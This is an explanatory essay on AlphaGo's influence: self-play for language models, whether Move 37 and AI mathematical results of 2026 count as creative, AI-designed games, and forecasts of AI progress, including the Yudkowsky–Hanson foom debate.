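Training is harder on problems without an exact checker. In *R-Zero* (2025), Chengsong Huang and colleagues had one copy of a model write mathematics questions for another. Nobody supplied the answers, so the system treated the most common answer among several attempts as correct. The model improved, but as the questions became harder, the share of these answers that were actually right fell from 79% to 63%. AlphaGo didn't have this problem, because it is no harder to tell who has won a game of Go when the opponent is stronger.

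Other groups have used real games and real software. In *SPIRAL* (2025), Bo Liu and colleagues had models play simple games, such as a tiny version of poker, against themselves and found that the models also got better at mathematics. Yuxiang Wei and colleagues at Meta trained a model to put bugs into existing software and then repair them, using the software's own tests to judge the results. This raised the model's score on a standard test of fixing real bugs by about 10 points.

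These experiments show that self-play can help a language model, but the gains are modest compared with those in Go. A model that trains on problems it writes can also fail to learn whole areas that those problems don't cover, much as KataGo failed to learn about ring-shaped groups that rarely came up in its own games.

### What came from elsewhere

The basic design of language models comes from the transformer, which Google researchers published in 2017 as a system for translation. For each piece of a text, a transformer calculates how much weight to give every other piece. AlphaGo used convolutional networks, which mainly detected local patterns on the board. Google describes the Gemini 2.5 models as mixture-of-experts transformers, in which each token passes through only part of the network. This reduces the computation needed to run a very large model. Both the transformer and mixture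 of experts came from research outside the AlphaGo project.

Pre-training on text at scale also came mostly from elsewhere. OpenAI showed with its GPT models that a transformer trained to predict text could translate, summarise and answer questions, and that it improved steadily with more data and computing power. Researchers at Google Brain popularised chain-of-thought prompting in 2022. ChatGPT appeared that November, before reasoning models or rewards for verified answers had become common, and its reinforcement learning used human feedback instead.

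Reinforcement learning for reasoning might well have developed without AlphaGo, since the basic algorithm was old and mathematics problems with known answers were easy to find. But AlphaGo was a famous example that gave researchers reason to expect the approach to work, and some of the people who later built Gemini gained experience by working on it. AlphaGo's tree search and value network, which produced Move 37, have had much less visible influence on language models than on AlphaProof.

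## Whether Move 37 was creative, and what AI has found since

Language models may have taken little from the search that produced Move 37, but Hassabis also values the move for its creativity, and his essay calls it a "creative spark". Go engines can confirm that the move was good, but whether it was creative depends on what "creative" means. Whether AI has become more creative since then is easiest to judge in mathematics, where AI systems solved several famous problems in 2026.

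### What "creative" could mean

The British cognitive scientist Margaret Boden called an idea creative if it is new, surprising and valuable. In her 1990 book *The Creative Mind*, she distinguished ideas that are new only to the person who has them from ideas that nobody has had before. She also described three kinds of creativity:

- Combinational creativity joins familiar ideas that people don't usually put together, as a poetic image does.
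- Exploratory creativity finds something new within an accepted set of rules, such as a new fugue in the style of Bach.
- Transformational creativity changes the rules, which makes ideas possible that weren't before. Composers who gave up writing in a key did this.

In a 2022 interview with the podcaster Lex Fridman, Hassabis ranked creativity on his own three-level scale. The lowest level is interpolation, such as drawing a typical cat after seeing a million pictures of cats. Next is extrapolation, such as finding a new strategy in a known game. The highest is invention, which would require a system to invent a game as good as Go. He told Fast Company Middle East in 2026 that people should be able to learn the game's rules in five minutes but need several lifetimes to master it, and that it should be beautiful and take only a few hours to play. He said Move 37 was creative but "not true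 out-of-the-box creativity", and that current systems were "nowhere near" passing his test.

Hassabis didn't think AI had to reach the top level to be useful in science. In a conversation at Stanford that McDowell (2026) introduced, he said he had been waiting for AI to come up with something novel before using it for science, and that AlphaGo's strategies were novel enough.

Move 37 fits Boden's exploratory kind of creativity, because the rules of Go had always allowed it. AlphaGo's search found an exception to professionals' unwritten rule that a shoulder hit on the fifth line gives away too much territory. One could argue that this made the move transformational, but the search did not evaluate the rule itself. If the move transformed anything, it was how people thought about Go. On Hassabis's scale, the move belongs in the middle, as extrapolation.

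### The case for and against Move 37

Lee made the best-known argument that the move was creative. In the 2017 documentary *AlphaGo*, he says he had thought of the program as a machine that calculated probabilities, but Move 37 changed his mind. "Surely, AlphaGo is creative," he says. Lee was famous for inventive play, so he knew what a creative move looks like. But he judged the move by what he saw on the board, as he would judge a human opponent's, not by how the program found it. His remark is good evidence that people would have called the move creative if a person had played it.

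The move's rarity, 1 in 10,000 by the policy network's estimate, supports only the "surprising" part of Boden's definition, since most rare moves are bad. Players' later habits are better evidence of value. Professionals still play moves they adopted from AI, such as the early corner invasion, but they learned these mostly from later programs. Move 37 suited a position that will hardly ever occur again, so players could copy the general idea but rarely the move.

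One objection to calling Move 37 creative is that people gave AlphaGo a fixed goal. It could look for ways to win but couldn't decide that something else mattered more. But most human players also only try to win, and a composer who writes to order can still be creative. The objection is stronger against calling AlphaGo an artist. Lee thought of Go as an art and could have chosen a move partly for its beauty, while AlphaGo had no way to take beauty into account.

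Another objection is that AlphaGo didn't understand why the move mattered. It couldn't explain the move, and professionals had to work out the reasons afterwards. But strong players often choose a move by feel and explain it later, and AlphaGo's value network must have learned something general about such positions, because it had never seen this one. Still, AlphaGo could use what it had learned only for playing Go, while a person can usually teach a good idea to someone else or try it on a different kind of problem.

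One could also object that the move came from calculation rather than creativity, because in Thore Graepel's account the search overrode the network's initial assessment. But the search relied on the networks' assessments throughout, and people also find ideas by trying many and keeping the few that work. Boden thought creativity could be explained in computational terms. If a mechanical explanation were enough to show that a move wasn't creative, a complete account of Lee's brain would also show that Move 78 wasn't creative.

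Move 37 was therefore creative by Boden's definition, in the exploratory sense. The objections are right that AlphaGo had no aims of its own and couldn't use its ideas outside Go, but those limits don't make the move any less new, surprising or good.

### Erdős's unit distance conjecture

Mathematics is a better place than Go to look for the higher kinds of creativity, because mathematicians can change their own rules. They define new objects, ask new questions and sometimes start new fields.

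In 1946 the Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. In a large square grid, nearly every point has four neighbours one unit away, which gives about 2*n* pairs. Erdős got more pairs by shrinking the grid. For example, 65 is a sum of two squares in two ways, 1 + 64 and 16 + 49, so nearly every point has 16 others at a distance of √65. Shrinking the grid until that distance is one unit gives about 8*n* pairs. Larger grids can use numbers that are sums of two squares in more ways, so the number of pairs per point keeps growing, but very slowly.

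Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. He thought that for any positive number δ, however small, the number of pairs would stay below *n*<sup>1+δ</sup> once *n* was large enough. On 20 May 2026 OpenAI announced that one of its internal models had disproved this. The model found arrangements with at least *n*<sup>1+δ</sup> pairs for some fixed positive δ and infinitely many values of *n*. OpenAI says mathematicians had generally believed since Erdős's original work that square grids were essentially the best possible.

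Erdős's grid already used a little number theory about sums of two squares. The model used far more advanced number theory, including class field towers, which are sequences of larger and larger number systems. *Automation Without Understanding* (2026) points out that mathematicians had developed these tools for entirely different purposes. The model was a general-purpose one, not a system built for mathematics.

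Nine mathematicians checked the proof and published their own explanation of it. One of them, the Fields medallist Timothy Gowers, wrote that he would have recommended it without hesitation to the *Annals of Mathematics*, the field's most prestigious journal. Daniel Litt of the University of Toronto called it the first autonomous AI result he found "exciting in itself", according to Ars Technica's *An OpenAI model solved a famous math problem* (2026). In *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026), the combinatorialist Noga Alon calls it an "outstanding achievement" and says there are several reasons AI tools can be better than people at finding such a construction.

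This is mainly combinational creativity, at a very high level. Few people who work on arrangements of points know class field theory well, and number theorists had little reason to work on a conjecture that most experts believed. A language model has learned from the literature of both fields, which probably helped it connect them.

A later experiment suggests the connection wasn't a fluke. *Stellar Colosseum* (2026) describes a system in which many copies of a Google model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, worked on the same problem without internet access. The system carried partial results and failed attempts forward through 15 rounds and produced a 22-page draft containing the central structure of OpenAI's solution. The researchers already knew the conjecture was false, which may have influenced how they set up the experiment. But if another company's model could find the same route, the idea could probably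 be reached from existing knowledge, even though no human had found it in 80 years.

### The Jacobian conjecture

The Jacobian conjecture concerns maps that move every point in space according to polynomials, which are formulas built only from addition and multiplication. A number called the Jacobian determinant measures how much a map stretches space near each point. If it is the same everywhere and not zero, the map never folds or crushes space locally. The conjecture was that another polynomial map can always reverse such a map, which would mean that it never sends two different points to the same place.

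The German mathematician Ott-Heinrich Keller stated the general version in 1939. According to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*, even famous mathematicians published proofs that turned out to contain errors. In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, posted a counterexample on X. In their independent computer check, *Formal Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture*, Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz (2026) note that Alpöge credited Akhil Mathew with prompting the question and Anthropic's model Claude Fable with the work that led to the map. The map sends a point (*x*, *y*, *z*) to a point with these three coordinates:

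- (1 + *xy*)³*z* + *y*²(1 + *xy*)(4 + 3*xy*)
- *y* + 3*x*(1 + *xy*)²*z* + 3*xy*²(4 + 3*xy*)
- 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*

Its Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, yet it sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) to the same point, (−1/4, 0, 0). A reader can check the three points with school algebra. The conjecture is therefore false in three or more dimensions.

The mathematician Terence Tao explains why the map was so hard to find. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (Tao, 2026), he calculates that the determinant of a map of this degree could have 1,329 unwanted coefficients, all of which must cancel. Each of the map's three polynomials has at most 120 coefficients to adjust, for a total of 360, which is far too few for the cancellation to be likely by chance. Tao concludes that brute force was very unlikely to find such a map.

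Others then found a geometric explanation, which Tao worked through. The map comes from multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one to get a cubic. A typical cubic is the product of three linear factors, and any one of them could have been the linear polynomial, so three different starting points lead to the same cubic. The hard part is restricting this construction to three dimensions so that the starting points still form ordinary space. One particular restriction works, and Tao says he has no "completely satisfactory geometric explanation" for why it does.

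Of the four mathematical results discussed here, this one is the most like Move 37. The counterexample already existed in a huge but well-defined set of possibilities, it looked bizarre when it appeared, and people worked out afterwards why it was good. That makes the result exploratory. The model showed more insight if it found the map by first thinking of polynomial multiplication than if it adjusted formulas until one worked, but we can't tell which happened from the formula alone.

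### The Unique Games Conjecture

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released papers by an AI model on 372 open problems. One paper proved the Unique Games Conjecture, which the computer scientist Subhash Khot proposed in 2002.

The conjecture can be explained with a network whose nodes each need a colour. Every link has a rule that pairs each colour at one end with exactly one colour at the other. If a colouring can satisfy every rule, it is easy to find, because one node's colour determines the colours of all the nodes connected to it. But Khot conjectured that, with enough colours, it is NP-hard to distinguish a network where some colouring satisfies 99% of the rules from one where no colouring satisfies even 1%. NP-hard means at least as hard as a large family of problems for which nobody knows an efficient general method.

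The result also limits how well computers can approximate the answers to many practical problems. For example, a program might have to divide a network into two groups with as many links as possible between them. A method from the 1990s guarantees at least 87.8% of the maximum. The conjecture implies that no efficient method can guarantee more, unless every problem in that large family is easy.

The complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz had worked towards a proof for years. Her husband, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, published the texts she sent him on the night of the release in *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026). She wrote that the proof "invents a completely new bizarre code with a noise test" and called the model's construction "alien craziness". In this field, a code is a way to write information so repetitively that a test can detect most errors by reading only a few symbols.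 Researchers had long relied on the long code and a more compact version called the short code, but the model used neither.

She was much less impressed by the writing. The paper cited earlier work without explaining why it applied, and she couldn't read it without help from AI. She still thought there might be a proof using a more natural code. People were also making progress on related questions. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) describes how three computer scientists hurried to publish their own milestone result when they heard rumours of the AI proof.

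Of the four results, this is the strongest evidence that AI can create a new tool instead of connecting existing ones. In *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, Gasarch (2026) makes fun of the idea that AI is "merely combining known ideas" while human mathematicians come up with new ones. The new code will be transformational in Boden's sense if it leads to methods that researchers hadn't considered possible, but it is ingenious exploration if it only works for this proof. Aaronson expects that mathematicians could do all sorts of new things with the ideas in OpenAI's papers once they understood them, though hardly anyone did in October.

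### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, from 1859, is about how regularly prime numbers occur. A standard formula predicts how many primes there are below any number *x*. If the hypothesis is true, the error in that prediction is never much larger than the square root of *x*. For *x* = 10<sup>16</sup>, the error would be at most very roughly 10<sup>8</sup>, or 100 million.

OpenAI's October release had already proved a weaker version, with *x*<sup>7/8</sup> in place of the square root, which allows an error of about 10<sup>14</sup> in the same example. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, call its significance "unprecedented", but rate its originality much lower. The paper containing the proof introduces a new sieve, a method for filtering numbers, and describes its contribution as making two existing methods work together.

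On 20 November Alpöge announced a proof of the full hypothesis, which he had found with Claude. *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?* (Pagel, 2026) describes a four-page note accompanied by 17 million lines of Lean, the language AlphaProof also uses. The Lean community certified the proof the next day.

djbinder (2026), in *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, credits the proof to Alpöge "working with internal Claude models", which makes it a joint result.

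The Riemann hypothesis is the most famous of the four problems, but its proof is the hardest to use as evidence that AI is creative. Alpöge is an expert, and an outsider can't tell how many of the decisive ideas were his. Lean can confirm that every step of the proof is valid, but it can't show who thought of the ideas or whether they were original. The unit distance result is better evidence of what a model can do alone, though it answers a much less famous question.

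### Whose questions were they?

The unit distance and Jacobian results are both counterexamples, which need only one case, while a general proof has to cover every case. But Leech and colleagues counted only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results in OpenAI's October release, or 21%. The first two results alone might suggest that AI is mainly good at searching for unusual objects, as AlphaGo searched for moves, but the October release doesn't support that explanation.

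Most of the release therefore consists of general results, but these can still come from combining known ideas. The mathematician Roman Sauer gave an example in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). OpenAI's model solved two problems that he says "could not be farther apart" using a favourite trick of his, which replaces one kind of geometric object with another from a different field. Sauer called the solutions "deeply creative", and added that mathematicians, too, are said to have only a few tricks that they apply again and again.

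All four problems came from people.

| Result | Who posed the problem | What the AI contributed | Boden's kind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture (disproved) | Erdős, 1946 | A construction from distant number theory | Mainly combinational |
| Jacobian conjecture (disproved) | Keller, 1939 | An explicit map that nobody had found | Exploratory |
| Unique Games Conjecture (proved) | Khot, 2002 | A new code and a test for it | Exploratory, perhaps transformational |
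| Riemann hypothesis (proved) | Riemann, 1859 | Part of a joint proof with Alpöge | Unclear, because the main ideas may have been Alpöge's |

None of these results has founded a new field, and none began with a question that an AI asked. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (August 2026) credited AI's greatest mathematical successes up to that point to the questions of Erdős, who was very good at posing clear problems. In reactions collected by Proofs and Prompts, Nicholas Williams points out that mathematicians also have to work out what the good conjectures should be. Henry Wilton describes open problems as a resource the community has built up over decades or even centuries.

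This doesn't prove that AI can't ask good questions. OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 existing problems, which tested whether it could answer questions, not think of them. A long proof also requires smaller inventions that nobody specifically requested, such as the new code in the Unique Games proof. And the AI co-scientist has suggested at least one hypothesis that José Penadés's group hadn't thought of but considered worth investigating. But a solved problem is much easier to recognise than a good new question, whose value may take years to become clear. The same difficulty applies to training, since a program can check a proof but can't easily reward a model for asking something interesting.

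### Can AI invent a game?

AI systems have been designing board games since before AlphaGo. In the late 2000s, the researcher Cameron Browne built Ludi, a program that combined and mutated the rules of existing games. Ludi then played each new game against itself and measured things like how often the lead changed and how often the game was drawn. Browne had chosen the measures that best predicted which games people liked. Ludi produced nearly 1,400 games, and only 19 met its standards.

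The best of them, Yavalath, went on sale in 2009. Two players take turns placing pieces on a board of hexagons. A player wins by getting four in a row but loses by getting three in a row first. Players can therefore force each other's moves by threatening four in a row, until one has to block in a place that completes a losing row of three. People still play Yavalath, and the rules take much less than five minutes to learn.

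A newer system, GAVEL, which Graham Todd and colleagues described in 2024, replaces Ludi's random mutations with a language model trained on a library of board games written in a formal language. The model rewrites parts of a game's rules, and the system plays the result to see whether it is balanced and gives players real choices. AlphaEvolve improves computer programs in much the same way.

Hassabis worked on a related problem in a 2020 paper with Nenad Tomašev, Ulrich Paquet and the former world chess champion Vladimir Kramnik. They used AlphaZero to test nine variants of chess, including one without castling. AlphaZero learned each variant from scratch, which showed how balanced the games were and how new strategies might develop. But people had chosen the rule changes that AlphaZero evaluated.

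Ludi and GAVEL show that a computer can invent a playable game, and Yavalath shows that people may enjoy one. No game designed by AI has come close to Go's depth or following, so none has passed Hassabis's test. Ludi and GAVEL also started from games that people had made, and people decided what would count as a good one. In Boden's terms, both systems mostly combined and explored, although they explored the rules themselves.

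The test is also very strict. Go developed over many centuries, and it took generations of players to discover how deep it was. Hardly any human designer has invented a game that meets this standard, so failing the test isn't good evidence that a system lacks human creativity. Self-play could speed up part of the test by measuring how far programs keep improving at a new game, since they soon run out of things to learn in a shallow one. It couldn't measure whether people would find the game beautiful or want to spend their lives on it.

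## What AlphaGo shows about the pace of AI progress

Hassabis opens his anniversary essay by saying that AlphaGo reached its milestone "a decade before many experts thought possible". In the same essay, Lee calls AlphaGo a preview of the AI era. Readers can check Hassabis's claim against forecasts from before 2016, but Lee's is harder to test because it depends on whether a leap in one game predicts progress in other areas.

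### Forecasts made before the match

Several well-informed people had put a date on the first win by a program against the best human players on the full board.

| Forecaster | Year of forecast | Date expected |
|---|---|---|
| Piet Hut, an astrophysicist and Go fan | 1997 | 2097, or later |
| Feng-hsiung Hsu, chief designer of Deep Blue | 2007 | By 2017 |
| Hiroshi Yamashita, a Go programmer | 2011 | 2015 |
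| Rémi Coulom, author of the Go program Crazy Stone | 2014 | About 2024 |
| Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about AI | 2014 | About 2024 |
| Michael Bowling, who built a near-perfect poker program | 2015 | By 2020 |

The ten-year estimate comes mainly from Coulom. In March 2014 Crazy Stone was given a four-stone head start and beat a top professional, and Coulom told *Wired* that winning without a head start might take ten years. He added that he didn't like making predictions. Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* gave the same estimate, assuming that programs would keep gaining about one rank a year.

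Schaeffer, Müller and Kishimoto wrote in *Go-bot, go* (2014) that progress had slowed in the previous few years and that programs would "eventually" play Go as well as the best humans, but they gave no date. Their program Fuego had beaten a top professional in 2009, but on a small 9-by-9 board.

Hut's forecast of a century, quoted from the New York Times in Wei's *Notch one more for computers*, had some basis at the time. At the end of 1997, the world's leading program, Handtalk, won only two of three games against young Taiwanese trainees despite a head start of 11 stones, according to computer-go.info's *A graphical representation of the increasing strength of computer Go programs*.

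Ten days before the match, AI policy researcher Miles Brundage (2016) argued in *AlphaGo and AI Progress* that AlphaGo's win over Fan Hui should have surprised people less than it did. He had asked Bowling for a forecast a year earlier and heard "five years at most". He also mentions a meeting of game AI specialists who had agreed that a serious effort by Google or another company could speed up progress. Brundage knew of no careful survey of expert opinion, and thought the predictions that it would take a decade rested on a few selected remarks.

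Hassabis's claim is therefore roughly true of Coulom and Bostrom, whose date was eight years after the match, but there is little evidence that it is true of "many experts". He made a stronger claim when he announced the win over Fan in January 2016, writing that experts had expected to wait at least another ten years. Only Hut's forecast supports a date of 2026 or later.

Hsu and Yamashita came closest, but that doesn't show they had a better way to forecast, because with half a dozen guesses spread over two decades, somebody was likely to be close. Hsu was right about the date but wrongly expected the brute-force search that had worked for Deep Blue to win at Go too. Yamashita extended a trend from a period of fast improvement that soon slowed down.

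### How far ahead of the trend AlphaGo was

According to records compiled in *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), earlier Go programs had improved by about one stone a year for three decades. Each year, they needed a head start one stone smaller to play an even game against the same opponent. Progress was uneven. In a yearly contest against teenage trainees, the head start with which a program could win fell from 17 stones to 13 in one year, but at another point it didn't fall for three years.

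AlphaGo's lead over this trend looks large in DeepMind's tests against other programs. Silver and colleagues gave Crazy Stone a rating of 1,929 and the version of AlphaGo that beat Fan a rating of 3,140. They treat 230 points as roughly one amateur rank, so the gap is about five ranks, or five years of progress at the old rate. DeepMind later rated the version that beat Lee at 3,739, nearly eight ranks above Crazy Stone.

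Games against people suggest a smaller lead. Crazy Stone beat strong professionals with a four-stone head start in 2013 and again in 2014. If it had then gained a stone a year, it would have needed no head start by about 2018, which would make AlphaGo about two years early. Games against people are probably the better measure, because ratings from games between programs tend to exaggerate how much stronger one of them would be against a human. But Crazy Stone's head start was the same in both years, and a forecaster who noticed the slowdown would have expected a date later than 2018. A fair estimate is that AlphaGo arrived two to eight years ahead of the trend.

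AI Impacts, a research group that Grace helped to found, also measures jumps in technology by how many years of earlier progress they equal. Its *Historic trends in chess AI* found no jump of more than ten years in the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018, and one notable jump of four years, in 2008. AlphaGo's jump of two to eight years was between half and twice that size.

Grace (2020), in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in Go*, estimates that Go programs took more than 30 years to get from the level of a human beginner to beyond the best humans. AlphaGo's rivals had also started to improve quickly. Brundage reports that a program from Facebook gained two or three ranks in a few months, and that an experimental version of the program Zen briefly reached 7 dan on the KGS server in January 2016, apparently because its author had added neural networks.

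### How much computing power explains

Grace estimates that faster computers account for about half of earlier Go programs' progress. Doubling a program's computing power added around 100 rating points, enough to win about 65% of games against the same program on the old hardware. Each further doubling added less.

AlphaGo used far more hardware than its predecessors. Brundage found no earlier cluster with more than about 36 ordinary processors, while the largest AlphaGo had 1,920, plus 280 graphics processors. He points out that AlphaGo with a single graphics processor was only slightly stronger than Crazy Stone and Zen, and doubts that most of the improvement came from the new methods.

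The full set of results from Silver and colleagues weakens this argument. They measured AlphaGo's rating on different hardware, with two seconds for each move:

| Graphics processors | Rating |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2,181 |
| 2 | 2,738 |
| 8 | 2,890 |
| 176 (as in the Fan Hui match) | 3,140 |
| 280 | 3,168 |

The second graphics processor added 557 points, and the next 278 together added only 430. With one graphics processor, AlphaGo's 40 search threads probably spent much of their time waiting for the neural networks, so that version doesn't show well what the methods could do. With two, AlphaGo still ran on a single machine and was about 800 points ahead of Crazy Stone. The hardware added beyond that explains about a third of the largest version's lead over Crazy Stone.

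Computing power mattered more in training, for which DeepMind had to generate tens of millions of games. Brundage thinks the same algorithms couldn't have produced a superhuman player 10 or 20 years earlier. He adds that if DeepMind had waited another 10 or 20 years, its program might have gone from amateur to superhuman in one step. The size of a jump thus depends partly on when somebody makes the effort. Before 2016, individuals, pairs and university groups had written most Go programs, while DeepMind had 15 to 20 people working on AlphaGo with Google's funding.

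Once AlphaGo had beaten Fan, simple extrapolation worked quite well. Brundage extended the relationship between hardware and rating to the longer thinking time of the Lee match and got a rating of about 3,500, roughly Lee's level. DeepMind was also improving the program, so he gave AlphaGo a very good chance of winning. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave it a 64% chance.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

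In 2008, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute known for his warnings about advanced AI, debated the economist Robin Hanson about "foom", their term for a single AI project improving so abruptly that it overtakes the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought this was a serious possibility, while Hanson expected many companies to advance together, buying and selling specialised parts. They resumed the argument in October 2017, when DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, the version that learned without human games.

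Yudkowsky (2017), in *AlphaGo Zero and the Foom Debate*, saw it as evidence for his side:

1. Hanson had expected the knowledge that people build up in each field to matter more than a system's basic design. AlphaGo Zero threw away centuries of Go knowledge and played better for it.
2. Hanson had also expected AI to need many components from many companies. AlphaGo Zero was simpler than its predecessors, and one laboratory had built it.
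3. Go programs went from never having beaten a professional to far beyond any human in about two years. No program had redesigned itself along the way, although Yudkowsky had based most of his case for foom on self-improvement.
4. Abrupt gains are therefore possible even without self-improvement, and it is harder to believe that general AI would have to advance slowly, one field at a time.

Yudkowsky accepted that AlphaGo Zero wasn't a general AI and that Go is a closed system in which a program can practise against itself. But people had the same closed system and needed centuries to learn what AlphaGo Zero learned in three days. Yudkowsky thought that if Hanson now wanted to say the real world contains facts no AI can pick up quickly, Hanson should write that down as an assumption and watch for evidence against it. Yudkowsky also admitted that he hadn't predicted AlphaGo and had lost money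 betting against such fast progress.

Hanson replied within days:

1. The disagreement was about whether one system could outpace the world across a range of tasks as broad as the economy. Rapid progress at a single task doesn't settle that.
2. Computer science has long had simple, general tools that beat people at narrow tasks, such as methods for sorting lists or fitting a line to data. AlphaGo Zero added one more.
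3. These tools haven't brought general AI close, because people solve most real problems with complicated combinations of them, and the main difficulty is managing the complexity.
4. One more simple tool is therefore little evidence that a general system would be simple. It would be better to look at how complex broad systems are, starting with the human brain.

At past rates of progress, Hanson had estimated, human-level AI might take centuries.

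Hanson was right that one board game is weak evidence about the whole economy. *AlphaGo Zero Is Not A Sign of Imminent Human-Level AI* (2018) makes the sceptics' familiar point that Go is hard only because it offers so many moves. But if every narrow success is just one more tool, it's hard to see what narrow success could have counted against Hanson. A reader who leaned towards his view suggested that it would favour Yudkowsky if AI systems kept becoming more capable over many years without becoming more complicated. According to AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, Hanson himself would see single innovations that greatly improved a system's performance as a reason to reconsider.

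### What has happened since 2017

Language models have gone a long way towards passing that reader's test. Commenting later on Yudkowsky's post, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo wrote that much of it also applied to OpenAI's GPT-2 and GPT-3. These models used a simple, standard design and a great deal of computing power, and they beat specialised programs at tasks they had not been specifically trained for. Their successors use much the same kind of network to write software and prove theorems. A single network now covers far more than Hanson's picture of complicated combinations would suggest, and his estimate of centuries looks much too long, although he can point out that the finished products also depend on search tools, checkers and enormous training efforts.

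Yudkowsky's point about human knowledge has held up less well. AlphaGo Zero needed only the rules of Go, but language models, even DeepSeek's R1-Zero, got their breadth from human writing.

No laboratory has stayed far ahead for long, either. In May 2018, seven months after DeepMind published AlphaGo Zero, Facebook released a free program built on the same methods, and anyone can now download KataGo, another Go program. In the autumn of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic produced proofs of famous conjectures within weeks of each other. So far this looks more like Hanson's world of many competing companies, though they have advanced much faster than he expected.

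The central claim of the foom argument is about an AI good enough at AI research to speed up its own improvement, and nobody has tested it yet. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* found no argument strong enough to justify expecting a large jump in that case, given how rare such jumps are in technology generally. AlphaGo Zero provides little evidence on this question, because people wrote its learning algorithm and the program never changed it.

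### What one game can tell a forecaster

AlphaGo showed that human ability is not a natural stopping point for AI. Go programs took decades to get from beginner to strong amateur, then less than two years to get from the level of a minor professional to better than any human. Brundage noticed the same pattern in Atari games, where programs were roughly level with people only around 2014 and 2015 before becoming much better than them. He suggested that human players span a fairly narrow range of possible skill levels. That seems right for professionals, but Grace's figure of 30 years shows that the full human range, from beginners upwards, is wide.

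The match also showed the risk of assuming that slow progress will stay slow. Coulom and Bostrom made sensible forecasts based on what small teams had achieved, but then a large company started working on the problem with a new method.

AlphaGo's win did not show which problem AI would solve next. Grace warns that people tend to notice the problems on which progress is unusually fast, and AlphaGo is famous for that reason. Brundage learned how little one success helps in predicting others when he made a set of forecasts for 2017. He gave a 70% chance that a program would surpass humans at *Montezuma's Revenge*, an Atari game in which rewards are rare, and a 60% chance that speech recognition would be essentially solved. Neither happened that year. In his *Review of my 2017 Forecasts*, he calculated a Brier score, a measure of forecasting error, of 0.22, compared with the 0.25 he would have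 scored by answering 50% to every question.

Lee's word "preview" is fair in hindsight, since AI soon mattered far outside Go. But someone who knew only about the match would have expected programs that learn by self-play to dominate the next decade of AI, and would probably not have predicted the rise of models trained on text.

### Forecasts at the end of 2026

Forecasters now have much broader evidence than a board game. On 20 November 2026, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported on models' time horizons in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Time horizons were about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks. METR finds that time horizons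 double about every 3.6 months, which is roughly tenfold growth a year. If that continued, they would reach nearly seven working weeks by November 2027.

These are mostly software tasks, and the ones behind the 27-hour figure have checkable answers, which is one of the features that made Go easy to learn. METR reports that models are improving at tasks that are hard to score, but nobody can measure this improvement as precisely. A 50% success rate is also too low for much real work.

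The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group that Kokotajlo later founded, expects the change to be abrupt. *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, published on 10 November 2026, reports that all of its forecasters think AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Until then, even the forecaster who expected it soonest had given it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They put the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually every task before 2028 at 35–65%. Their main evidence is an estimate that AI is already speeding up research at one laboratory, which would be an early form of the feedback that Yudkowsky and Hanson argued about. An estimate from a single laboratory is weak evidence for such a large change in the forecast, although METR's trend points in the same direction.

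Hassabis is more cautious. He told his hosts in Seoul in April 2026 that he expected AGI within five years, and in August he told his staff that it felt "close at hand". He may be forecasting something harder, since his AGI would have to be able to invent a game as good as Go. He also led a company that sells AI, and people tend to be optimistic when they announce a partnership.

Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that capabilities will keep improving quickly, but expect people and organisations to determine how quickly AI has effects. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, also published on 10 November, they describe a "growing chasm" between AI's abilities on tasks with verifiable answers and on open-ended tasks. They take the automation of AI research seriously without assuming that it leads to superintelligence.

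Go is about the least likely field for their argument to hold in, because professionals could adopt the new programs with almost no obstacles. A player could download one, study with it that evening and try out its moves the next day, without having to persuade an employer or regulator. Go openings changed within a few years. In medicine, a drug that an AI system suggests still has to go through years of trials in patients, however quickly the system came up with it. Kapoor and colleagues could therefore be right about hospitals even if the AI Futures Project is right about 2027. The two groups disagree more directly about AI laboratories, which can adopt a new model almost as easily as a Go player can.
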